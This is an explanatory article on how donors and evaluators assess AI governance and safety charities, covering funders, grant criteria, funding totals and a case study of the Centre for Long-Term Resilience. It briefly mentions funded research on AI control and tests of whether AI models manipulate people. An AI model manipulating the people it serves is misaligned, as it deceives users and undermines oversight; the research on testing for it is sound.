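# How AI governance and AI safety charities are evaluated: criteria, evidence and track records

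## Who evaluates AI governance organisations, and for whom?

AI governance organisations are non-profit groups that try to influence how governments and companies develop, test and regulate artificial intelligence. Most of them depend on donations. Few donors have the time or contacts to assess these organisations themselves, so a small number of specialists do most of the assessment. An evaluator is a person or organisation that investigates organisations and recommends which ones donors should fund. A grantmaker decides where philanthropic money goes, and in this field often acts as an evaluator too. A grantee is the organisation or person that receives a grant.

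Suppose a donor has $50,000 and two groups ask for it. One is a think tank that drafts rules for reporting AI accidents and briefs legislators' staff. The other campaigns for a state law that would make AI companies publish their safety plans. Both can list meetings, reports and press coverage, but neither can point to a life saved, because the disaster they hope to prevent has not happened and might not have happened even without their work. If ten years passed without a disaster, the donor still could not tell from that alone which group had deserved the money.

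A donor to global health has better evidence to go on. GiveWell, an American evaluator founded in 2007, recommends programmes such as the distribution of insecticide-treated bed nets. In randomised trials, researchers have given nets to villages chosen by lot and compared child deaths there with deaths in villages that received none. From the difference and the price of a net, GiveWell can estimate the cost of averting a death and rank very different programmes on one scale. In late 2025 it would fund only programmes that it thought at least eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark, which derives from cash transfers to poor households. On that basis it committed $418 million in grants in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The estimates have weaknesses (for example, a trial in one country may predict little about another), but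 they start from a measured outcome that matters.

Evaluators of AI policy work have no such count. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide that draws on interviews with grantmakers, says they usually rely on a mixture of rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with peers and the results of similar past grants. It says they use calculations for smaller problems, such as estimating the chance that a bill gets through Congress. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety and the main funder of 80,000 Hours, uses a numerical threshold in global health but not in AI safety. Its global health grants are meant to do at least 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving that dollar to a person with an income of $50,000.

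### What the organisations do

Think tanks and campaigns are two of several kinds of applicant. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a policy research group, advises on biosecurity and AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical expertise in government. Both received $150,000 in 2024 from a Longview Philanthropy fund, and six European civil society groups shared $733,000 from it for work on the EU's AI Act. Some organisations test models, such as METR, which is best known for a graph of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Others do technical research. Redwood Research, for example, studies how to use an AI system safely when nobody can be sure of its intentions. Training programmes such as the MATS fellowship and BlueDot Impact's courses supply people to all the other kinds of organisation.

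The lines between these kinds shift, sometimes because of evaluators. 80,000 Hours reports that Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy add a fellowship in practical policy skills to its research. The institute had already considered the idea, and the advice and the grant convinced it to go ahead. An evaluator who helps shape a programme and later praises it is partly assessing their own work.

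An organisation's legal form limits what it can do with a gift. In the United States, a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can receive tax-deductible donations, but it must stay out of election campaigns. It also may not make lobbying a substantial part of its activity, because Congress did not want to subsidise lobbying through the deduction. Many charities choose to follow a fixed formula, which lets them spend on lobbying up to 20% of their first $500,000 of annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the remainder, with a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $5 million a year may therefore spend $400,000 on lobbying. An organisation under section 501(c)(4) may lobby for its cause without a ceiling, but its donors get no deduction. Advocacy groups often run a charity for research and public education and a 501(c)(4) affiliate for lobbying.

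So the think tank in the example can probably take the $50,000 as a deductible gift, but the campaign for the state law may need a different kind of funding. This difference also affects grantmakers. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of small donations, explained in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that a meaningful share of the most exciting grants, including ones close to policy and advocacy, were also legally awkward for the charity that hosted the fund.

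### The ideas behind a recommendation

Because there are no deaths to count, an evaluator usually begins with an organisation's theory of change, the steps by which it expects its work to lead to the outcome it wants. A think tank might expect its researchers to draft a reporting rule, a legislator to put it into a bill, the bill to pass, regulators to hear of accidents sooner, and a company to fix a dangerous fault before it does serious harm. The evaluator can check whether the early steps happened but has to guess at the later ones.

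If the bill passes, twenty other groups may also have worked for it. The problem of attribution is deciding how much of the outcome one of them caused. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation or the gift. For example, the think tank may have written every word of the bill, but if the legislator would have got much the same text from a university a month later, the think tank's counterfactual impact was to provide it a month sooner.

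A donor also has to consider marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the good done by the next dollar given rather than by the average dollar spent so far. A famous institute may have nothing urgent left to buy, while an obscure one may need $50,000 to hire its first researcher. For this reason, the managers of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund look at what additional money would do as well as how cost-effective the existing work has been, according to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*. Room for more funding is the amount an organisation could put to good use on top of what it already expects to receive. A think tank that could use $2 million next year and expects $1.8 million has room for $200,000.

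Even when an organisation has room for a gift, the gift can in effect fund something else. This is called funging, and it happens when one donor's gift leads another funder to give less to the same organisation and more elsewhere. If Coefficient had planned to fill the think tank's gap, the donor's $50,000 leaves the think tank with the same budget it would have had anyway. Coefficient can then spend $50,000 more on its next choice, which may be a good use of the money but isn't one the donor chose.

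Many evaluators in this field practise hits-based giving, which means they fund many projects that will probably fail because they expect a few large successes to make up for the rest. The ARM Fund gives the example of a niche policy proposal, which governments may ignore or which may shape national policy. The approach is reasonable, but it makes poor judgement hard to detect, since even nine failures in ten would fit the evaluators' expectations. Asking evaluators for probabilities and checking their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur, would partly address this. If a well-calibrated evaluator gives each of ten bills a 30% chance of passing, about three should pass.

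### The evaluators and their paymasters

Large funders with their own staff direct most of the money. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who still supply most of its funds. According to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), other donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion for all causes in 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts 43 Coefficient grant staff on teams that focus on AI. Coefficient publishes essays on its strategy and a database of grants, but the database is incomplete. Manifund found no entry for Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a stake in OpenAI, has published less.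 In June 2026 it said it was finalising over $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had still not published a list of them on November 1.

Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge advise wealthy people. Longview charges its clients nothing and looks for those who give at least $1 million a year. Most of its advice goes only to the client. According to Manifund, the only public figure for Longview's private Frontier AI Fund is that it supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview does publish an outline of the checks it makes before a grant is paid, which cover the grantee's governance, legal registration and any large changes ahead. These checks can show that an organisation is sound, but not that its work matters. Founders Pledge, which depends on donations, serves entrepreneurs who have pledged to donate part of what they earn from selling their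 companies. It publishes research reports and runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund.

In a pooled fund, a few managers spend money from many donors. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism, was the oldest in this field. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in all. By design, most of the fund's managers had other jobs in AI safety. The fund kept a public database and wrote reports on its decisions, but it had posted no grant updates since early 2024, according to the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The Astralis Foundation pools gifts from over a dozen donors, refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees, and publishes no totals on its site. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has made more than 150 grants since 2023 with about one full-time staff member.

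Twelve part-time recommenders, two of them anonymous, scored applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026. The fund used the S-process, which combines several evaluators' estimates of the value of each additional dollar into one allocation of grants. It publishes the grants and the amounts. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was its only funder until Moskovitz joined that year. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, runs a similar process for several funders at once and charges them a fee of 5% on top of their grants. Two-fifths of the fee goes to the evaluators.

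On Manifund, the platform that publishes the bulletin, applicants post their proposals in public, anyone can give, and "regrantors" spend budgets on their own judgement. Manifund moved about $6 million through 144 grants in 2025. Its bulletin is therefore a survey of funders written by one of them, though no one else has published one as full. Some individuals also publish lists and reasoning under their own names, and they are freer than funders to criticise named organisations in print. Michael Dickens writes at length about where to send a personal donation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, publishes a guide to non-profits and also sits on the Lightcone Commons panel.

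### How much money there is

80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave about $9 million to AI safety work in 2017, and its best guess is that philanthropists had given the field under $5 billion in total by mid-2026. Most of the growth came from Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026, of which $352 million came in August alone. The category covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, but its name doesn't mention policy, so these sums can't be taken as the budget for AI governance.

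Other totals for the same year differ because they count different things. Manifund's $409 million for 2025 combines $324.3 million from Coefficient's AI fund and $85.0 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks, both listed in Coefficient's public database. Coefficient privately supplied the "over $400 million" figure in 80,000 Hours' guide. Manifund counts all $35 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 funding, although *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns only about $29 million of that to AI. Allowing for these differences, Manifund's figures give a fair picture of proportions.

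| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Macroscopic (a Swiss non-profit) | $30m | $100m |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Six smaller funders | about $32m | about $93m |

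Coefficient gave about 72% of the total in the 2025 column, and would give about 54% of the 2026 total if every expectation is met. But the rows are not independent, and an organisation's grants from three of these sources may come from only two donors. Moskovitz is the source of most of the money in the first row, $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and about $5 million of Lightcone Commons' first round. Tallinn provided the other $34 million of the Fund's main round and offered Lightcone Commons $10 million.

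The right-hand column also mixes promises with payments. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 for all causes. Its $1 billion for GiveWell's programmes and $1 billion for AI would use all of that, leaving nothing for animal welfare or biosecurity, so the figures probably count different things. Some of the commitments run for several years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, will receive its $68 million over three years.

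### The money from AI company shares

People in the field expect much more funding. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares in November 2026. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. These are pledges and paper values, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

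The commonly used estimate predates the listing. In May, *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) added up three pools: the OpenAI Foundation's 26% of a company then worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion; about $90 billion from Anthropic's founders; and about $60 billion from its employees. If donors spent 10% of this $370 billion each year, they would give $37 billion annually. Ransohoff reaches $100 billion by doubling the valuations and raising the spending rate to 15%. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected roughly $40 billion a year. That figure was Ransohoff's $37 billion, rounded up, and Berger had told Smith only that donors would give this much if they spent as fast as Ransohoff had modelled.

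The spending rate is the weakest part of the estimate. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public discussion with Berger in July 2026, the political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that the rich have tended to give 1% or 1.5% a year, even during public campaigns for more. At that rate, Ransohoff's pool would yield about $4 billion to $6 billion. Reich also recognised that the estimate could be too low, since donors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade have reason to spend before it does. None of this money is set aside for AI safety. Still, 5% of $37 billion would roughly equal the total that the funders in the table expect to give in 2026, and much of it would come from people with a stake in the companies that governance groups want to regulate.

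### What is left for small donors

While the large sums grew, the two public funds that small donors had relied on announced that they would close. Longview had opened its Emerging Challenges Fund to everyone in August 2022. Longview Philanthropy reported that the fund took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025. That is an average of about $690 each. The fund has granted a little over $3.5 million in total, or 1% of what Coefficient committed in August 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026) attributes the closure to the sustained attention a public fund needs and to Longview's greater strength in advising major donors.

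The Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026. Its managers had other work that they thought more valuable, and *Closing the LTFF* says the fund's record reflects the judgement of particular people, so a new team should not inherit it along with the name. The old managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through Lightcone Commons. The rest will seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, plans to make grants typically below $150,000 and promises quarterly reports. Neither closure notice gives poor results as a reason. Small gifts and small grants need a lot of attention per dollar, and the people able to give that attention now manage larger sums.

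Few other organisations are ready to take on this work. Moore (2026), a survey of the effective giving movement as of May 2026, found only nine bodies with three or more full-time staff on evaluation or grantmaking in any cause. Founders Pledge was the only impact-focused evaluator that covered AI risks. Moore classes Coefficient, Longview and several others as grantmakers in this area. The distinction is useful to outsiders, who can see where a grantmaker's money goes without getting any advice from it. By Moore's rough figures, based on unpublished data, Coefficient and GiveWell account for about 80% of the money that the movement directs. The share going to global catastrophic risks, including AI, rose from about 20% in 2024 to about 30% in 2025. Excluding Coefficient, it fell from about 20% to about 10%.

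Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income, evaluates the evaluators by asking whether a fund is among the most cost-effective places to give within a cause. Since 2023 it had relied on two funds for catastrophic risks, both now closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that the charity approached eight possible replacements and found one available and ready, Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when there will be some grants to examine. Until then Giving What We Can lists that fund and Founders Pledge's fund on its platform without recommending either, and it will hold back at least part of the money it has received since October.

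A donor with $50,000 has too little for Longview's private funds, which start at $100,000, or for Coefficient, which seeks partners giving more than $250,000 a year. Lightcone Commons might take the money, since it requires only a real chance that a donor will distribute $50,000 in the coming round. A donor with $690 can still give to the Transformative AI Fund or to a project on Manifund, but can no longer rely on a recommendation from Giving What We Can.

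## What criteria must an organisation meet to be recommended?

Founders Pledge, the only impact-focused evaluator in Moore's survey that covers AI risks, publishes its criteria in *Our approach to charity*. Its researchers first choose a problem, looking at its scale, how little money other funders give to it, and how hard coordination and political resistance make it to solve. They then choose the most promising solutions. Finally, they draw up a long list of organisations working on those solutions, with help from experts, like-minded philanthropists and internet searches. The project takes between two and six months.

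Founders Pledge scores each organisation on its long list against six criteria: track record, strength of team, room for more funding, strength of future projects, evidence of cost-effectiveness, and due diligence concerns, which include transparency. Organisations that score highly on all six go onto a shortlist, which usually has three to ten entries. Founders Pledge then examines these in more depth on the same criteria. Researching an organisation that it ends up recommending takes about 20 days of research time.

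For AI, the researchers settled on four priorities, and Founders Pledge announced a recommendation for each. It recommended the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, for resilience, which means being able to cope when an AI system becomes dangerous despite efforts to prevent it. It also recommended the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, for improving governments' capacity; the Effective Institutions Project (EIP), which tries to get companies, governments and donors to cooperate, for coordination; and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for technical safety.

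Starting with the problem means that nobody has to review every charity in the field. It also means that the choice of priorities can count against an organisation before anyone has looked at it. A group that campaigns for a halt to AI development does not fit easily under any of the four priorities, however well it is run, and Founders Pledge accepts that its method may miss some excellent organisations. The priorities also depend on how the problem is diagnosed, and one reader of the announcement disputed the diagnosis. Founders Pledge had argued that AI companies cut corners because the harm falls on the rest of society. The reader replied that a catastrophe would kill the developers too, so the real problem is that nobody can predict what AI will do. Founders Pledge's view implies that a donor should fund regulation, while the reader's implies funding research into AI's likely effects.

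### The six criteria in a policy group

A policy group's track record is hard to judge, partly because many others usually worked for the same change. Founders Pledge also points out that most advocacy campaigns bring about a change sooner rather than cause one that would never have happened otherwise, and that a later government may repeal it. If a think tank helped to pass a law on reporting AI accidents, the evaluator has to judge how much sooner the law passed as a result and how long it will last. The obvious evidence is testimony from the legislators and officials involved. If only the group's own staff give it credit, that should count against it. Even a real success may be a poor guide to future results, since it may have depended on a scandal or a sympathetic minister. Founders Pledge therefore treats a good record largely as a sign of general competence. In *The Big Nonprofits Post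 2025*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) gives past work more weight. He wants donors to reward people for what they have already done, so that others can expect to be rewarded too.

The team matters more in policy than the published research might suggest, because advice has no effect unless somebody in power listens. In the previous edition of *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz (2024) was especially keen to rely on people who had shown they could build and use connections. An evaluator might look for staff who have drafted laws or worked for a legislator, and worry about a group whose access depends on one person. But the field is small, and evaluators often know the people they are judging. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens (2024) disclosed friendships at METR and at Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers. Dickens's reasons for liking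 Palisade included a belief that its staff were competent.

Evaluators rarely publish a figure for room for more funding, although it looks like the easiest criterion to check. Founders Pledge says in its profile *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* that the institute could use considerable additional money for operations staff, research and advice to policymakers, but it doesn't name a sum. Mowshowitz sorts organisations into three bands: those that could fill their needs with less than about $250,000, those that need up to about $2 million, and those that could make good use of more. METR needed no more funding in 2024 because it had just received a large grant.

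A wide funding gap can be a warning as well as an opportunity. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for mandatory safety standards, wanted $1.6 million for 2025 and was well short of that. Mowshowitz and Dickens both thought highly of the group in 2024, but *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors* reports that it later shut down. A gift to a group that far short of its target may achieve very little unless others give too.

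Mowshowitz also objects to how donors use this criterion. If they fund only work that would otherwise stop, an organisation does best by leaving its most valuable work unfunded and asking for help to save it, while a prudent organisation that funds its core work first gets nothing. This is a good argument against a large funder adopting such a rule, since grantees will learn to exploit it. It applies less to someone who gives $50,000 once, because a single gift of that size will hardly affect how anyone budgets.

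Because political opportunities come and go, Founders Pledge looks especially closely at how a policy group chooses its future projects. A think tank that plans to draft a bill should be able to say what it would do if the bill's sponsor lost an election. General plans for growth are harder to test. In *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, for example, Founders Pledge says that EIP would use extra money to continue its current work, hire staff and approach more institutions. A project with a deadline is easier to assess, but its urgency can make it look more valuable than it is, since a report that reaches a regulator on time achieves nothing if the regulator ignores it.

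Founders Pledge assesses cost-effectiveness by trying to build a rough model of each shortlisted organisation's marginal impact. Many evaluators of policy groups instead compare a group's budget with its visible results. Dickens did this with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre that had received $105 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The centre reportedly had considerable political influence, but Dickens could not find any visible benefit from it. This comparison is fair to groups that work in public, but it undervalues confidential advice and gives too much credit to a group that puts its name on a law that twenty others also worked on.

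Confidential work makes due diligence difficult too. An evaluator should worry if a charity will not say who funds it, but the usual legal and financial checks cannot show whether its advice is good. Mowshowitz had high confidence in EIP partly because private information showed that EIP had helped to improve safety practices at a major AI company. Readers cannot check this. Mowshowitz refers them to a Founders Pledge write-up for the achievements that EIP can discuss, so the Mowshowitz and Founders Pledge endorsements share much of their public evidence. Dickens will not give to an organisation whose activities are unclear, but concedes that explaining itself takes time from its work.

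Founders Pledge publishes no weights for the six criteria. Its preference for high scores on all of them is also hard to reconcile with hits-based giving, which it endorses. A two-person team with an excellent idea but no track record would score badly on the first criterion and perhaps on the fifth. Either the researchers make exceptions for such groups, or the method favours organisations that others have already funded.

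### How Longview investigates a grant

Longview considers many of the same criteria by asking questions about a particular grant. According to Longview's *Grantmaking*, its staff begin with a long list of projects from their own research and their network of experts. A good group that nobody in the network knows could easily be missing from the list. For the most promising projects, the staff ask what the biggest effects of the grant would be, which premises the case depends on, how competent the key people are and what has happened with similar work. They also ask what would happen if Longview did not recommend the grant, including whether someone else would fund it. In the second stage, they resolve the open questions, settle the budget and make concrete predictions about the grant's effects.

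The staff also consider what harm a grant might do. Founders Pledge has no separate criterion for this, though a researcher could raise it as a due diligence concern. The risk of harm matters more in policy than in most charity work, because a clumsy campaign can turn a technical question into a partisan one, and a weak law can use up the political will for a stronger one. An able team with a good record, a clear plan and room for more funding might meet all six of Founders Pledge's criteria while pursuing a policy that makes things worse.

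Longview recommends a grant if at least two members of its team regard the opportunity as exceptional, so a proposal can succeed even when their colleagues are unconvinced. This suits hits-based giving, where the best ideas may look odd to most people, but it gives less protection when an unconvinced colleague has noticed a real danger.

The client then receives a written report that includes the best case against the grant, Longview's reasons for recommending it anyway, numerical predictions and a plan for tracking the grant's progress. After the grant is paid, staff check in with the grantee and consider whether the grant has made the world better, how it compares with their expectations and whether they would make it again. A renewal requires a new investigation. These are good practices, but outsiders cannot see how often Longview is right, because most of its reports go only to clients.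 Founders Pledge publishes more of its reasons, though its account of its 2026 AI grants includes neither a case against each grant nor any probabilities.

### Founders Pledge's grants in 2026

As well as recommending organisations, Founders Pledge makes grants through its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five of these grants, totalling $1,164,600. Members of the Founders Pledge community gave $200,000 of this, and the rest came from the fund.

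| Grantee | Amount | Purpose | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people | The EU AI Office must enforce standards on manipulation but lacks the capacity to test for it |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month task force on the same subject | The Office needs usable measures before its new powers begin in August 2026 |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of test results in a common format | Researchers cannot compare results when nobody records the testing conditions |
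| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and communications in the UK | Political support for the UK's AI safety institutions has weakened |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations | Groups duplicate work and contradict one another when a major model appears |

About two-thirds of the money went to testing. Founders Pledge thinks regulators now have the authority to test advanced models but not the means to do it well. An earlier test by FAR.AI had led Google to change its Gemini model, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, had adopted EvalEval's data format. Results like these are better evidence than a list of meetings. But the two largest testing grants, worth $700,000, also depend on the EU AI Office using what the grantees produce, and Founders Pledge does not estimate how likely that is.

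The grant to Apart shows why a verdict on one project may not apply to another. In 2024 Mowshowitz had only low confidence in Apart, because it was unclear whether hackathons, short events at which participants build something together, could contribute much to AI safety. Founders Pledge was funding the task force, not hackathons, so an evaluator could share that doubt and still think the task force worth $200,000.

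For Future Matters, there is fairly good evidence that members of its network wanted help with coordination. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can break into computer networks, dozens of safety and governance organisations each had to work out a response alone. Founders Pledge says that some missed their chance to influence events and that their public messages conflicted. Other organisations had already handed Future Matters two international coordination groups that they could not keep running. This does not show that a joint message would have changed any decision, and organisations that disagree about policy may not want one.

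### The case for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Founders Pledge first published a profile recommending CLTR in August 2023, according to *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a reference entry on the think tank. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* gives the purpose of its support as improving UK policy on extreme risks, through research and direct advice to senior officials. The 2026 grant paid for large-scale polling, a newsroom and coordinated messages with other groups. Founders Pledge's argument for it has roughly seven premises:

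1. CLTR has advised senior UK officials on AI for several years. (Documented.)
2. The UK has built institutions that make AI safer, above all the AI Security Institute, which tests models before release. (The institute's existence is documented. A sceptic would deny that it makes much difference.)
3. Political support for these institutions has weakened, and a government could dismantle them quickly. (The first half is documented in part. The second is a judgement.)
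4. Polling and press coverage can help to protect them. (A judgement that a sceptic would deny.)
5. CLTR is the right group for this work and needs the money. (A judgement.)
6. Defending the institutions now costs far less than rebuilding them later. (A judgement.)
7. If they survive, other countries can follow the UK's example. (A judgement that a sceptic would deny.)

The evidence for CLTR's access to government is good. Mowshowitz lists endorsements of its influence from a former special adviser to the prime minister, a senior policy adviser and the philosopher Toby Ord. He also consulted a trusted contact with experience in the UK government, who thought well of CLTR. Its influence on particular decisions is less clear. The government had become more interested in regulating the most advanced models, but Mowshowitz found it hard to say how much of that change was due to any one group.

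Some evidence also supports the claim that the politics had turned. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) recounts that in 2025 the UK refused to sign an international statement on AI in Paris and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which now concentrates on security risks. But the institute still operates, and Founders Pledge itself praises its testing. Ritchie (2026), in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, saw an opening for new law and argued that a government under Andy Burnham should deliver the binding rules that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto, and that this would be good politics. If Ritchie is right, a donor might have preferred to pay for CLTR's advice on a bill rather than for a campaign to defend what already existed.

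Founders Pledge supports its view that publicity would help by citing coverage that CLTR's newsroom had placed in *The Times*, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and on BBC Radio. This shows that CLTR can get stories published, but not that a minister has changed course because of one. Evaluators disagree about the value of polls. Reviewing the AI Policy Institute, an American polling group, Dickens expected each additional poll to be worth much less than the last. Mowshowitz had high confidence in the group because somebody has to show what the public thinks, though he accepted that people hold their opinions on AI weakly and give them low priority. Polls are probably most useful when politicians have misjudged voters' views, but Founders Pledge does not say whether British ministers had.

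CLTR's record in private advice is only a partial guide to how well it will run a public campaign. The two may even conflict, since officials might confide less in a think tank that is organising press coverage to pressure them. It is also unclear whether CLTR needed Founders Pledge's money. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* reports a recommended grant of £4 million over three years (about $5.1 million at the time) and an offer to match up to £3 million from other donors. Founders Pledge's $100,000 is about 2% of the £4 million, and its account of the grant does not mention CLTR's budget or the size of any funding gap. CLTR could have paid for the polling anyway if it still had general funds to spare, though the gift might have brought in another $100,000 if the matching offer was still open.

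Defending an institution is cheaper than rebuilding it only if the institution is in enough danger. Founders Pledge may well be right about the cost of rebuilding, because expert staff would be hard to replace. But if the institute would have survived without the campaign, the campaign saved no money.

The hope that other countries will copy the UK is the weakest part of the case, because they could reasonably copy the EU instead. Founders Pledge describes the EU as furthest ahead because its AI Office has legal enforcement powers, while the British and American institutes rely on voluntary cooperation. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the UK set up its institute in 2023 but held back from regulating the development of the most advanced models.

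Someone with Dickens's views would reject the case at an earlier step, by denying that voluntary testing prevents disasters. Dickens objected that METR's most obvious route to impact requires companies to give it access, which they often refuse, and then to stop development when it finds something dangerous, which they probably won't do. The same could be true of the AI Security Institute. Dickens accepts that METR's tests might one day give policymakers a template for regulation, and thinks this route is more promising. A donor who gives that possibility more weight can value the institute highly even if no company ever stops work because of its findings.

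### Evaluators who put their world view first

Mowshowitz and Dickens spend much less time on each organisation than Founders Pledge does, but they say more about the beliefs behind their choices. Readers who disagree with those beliefs can therefore see which verdicts to discount. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) wants a global ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe, and puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50%. Dickens calls campaigning for a pause the least bad plan available, but does not expect it to work and admits to having no strong argument for preferring it.

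Dickens's 2024 reviews took one to two hours each, compared with Founders Pledge's 20 days. Dickens stopped each review on finding a reason not to donate, and did not show drafts to the organisations. Dickens also stated a rule of thumb of avoiding groups that Open Philanthropy has funded, being 80% confident that it has bad judgement on AI policy. Dickens later explained that the rule had not really affected the choices, because the reviews looked directly at what each group was doing. Such short reviews can get basic facts wrong. For example, Dickens wrote that the Centre for the Governance of AI appeared to focus on alignment research, when it mostly does policy research. After a reader objected, Dickens agreed that its publications did look more like policy work. Dickens's opinions of most of the groups had not changed a year later.

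Mowshowitz's lists grew out of work as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 and 2025, which left no time to investigate every promising applicant seriously. Mowshowitz says that relying heavily on heuristics was inevitable, and urges donors to apply their own theory of what works. One heuristic is to give training programmes less priority because other funders are likely to support them. Each entry in the 2024 list has a confidence level, which often reflects how much Mowshowitz could verify, and even low confidence is meant as praise. FAR.AI, for instance, received a medium rating because the verification was second-hand. An organisation's absence from the 2025 list is harder to interpret, because the list omits, without explanation, organisations that Mowshowitz considers poor choices for extra money, those that asked not to appear and those that Mowshowitz does not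 know.

The two evaluators disagreed about CLTR in 2024. Mowshowitz called it a solid choice with medium confidence, but Dickens would not have funded it even with a lot more money. Mowshowitz relied mainly on people who knew CLTR's work with the government, while Dickens skimmed several of its reports and commented on two. The better one, about how AI companies manage risk, proposed outside auditors without giving them real power. Dickens found the other, a response to the government's plans for regulation, mostly vacuous, with recommendations nobody could object to, such as making sure that regulators have enough expertise. Dickens reasoned that a group with poor reports probably gives poor advice in private too.

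They disagree about whether a think tank's reports are a fair sample of its work. The reports may not be, because a group that wants officials to keep asking for its advice has good reason to be bland in public. Dickens considered this possibility and thought that being bland for this reason would be a bad and deceptive strategy. CLTR's public position also became firmer. In *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson later welcomed the government's recognition that the most advanced systems would need binding requirements, but complained that it was moving too slowly. Well-placed officials are probably a better source of evidence about a think tank's influence than its website. But Dickens also cares whether the advice reduces the risk of extinction, and an official who found CLTR helpful may not know whether it does.

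Mowshowitz and Dickens disagreed about the Future Society, which works on AI standards and policy, for much the same reason. Mowshowitz had high confidence in it because credible sources said it had helped make the EU's AI Act address the most advanced general-purpose models. Dickens found its publications almost entirely irrelevant to existential risk. One submission on the Act used the word "extinction" once, without discussion.

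Dickens also disagreed with Founders Pledge. By November 2024, its seven AI policy recommendations included the three organisations Dickens liked least. Dickens had hoped to delegate the choice to an expert but found these disagreements too large to do so.

PauseAI organises protests and campaigns for an international halt to AI development. The two evaluators' disagreement over it is of a different kind, because it is about whether a pause is the right policy. Mowshowitz does not think a pause is anywhere near the best policy at the moment, but he gave the group medium confidence because he thinks people who believe in a pause should say so. He advises donors who agree with PauseAI to support it and says that others have better options. Dickens does agree, and made PauseAI US the main recipient of his donations that year. Another 20 days of research into the group's staff, budget and plans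 would not settle this disagreement.

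## Can the value of an extra dollar be calculated?

Mowshowitz and Dickens could have put their disagreement over PauseAI into numbers. Each would have had to state how much a donation raises the chance of a pause and how much good or harm a pause would do. The usual formula for a policy grant combines these two quantities with the cost:

Value per dollar = (p₁ − p₀) × V ÷ C

Here p₁ is the probability of the outcome if the donor makes the grant, and p₀ is the probability if the donor does not. The difference is the grant's effect on the chance of success, so p₀ must account for what other groups and funders would do anyway. V is the value of the outcome compared with what would happen otherwise, in a unit such as dollars or years of healthy life. If a campaign only makes a change happen sooner, V is the benefit per year multiplied by the number of years gained. C is the cost.

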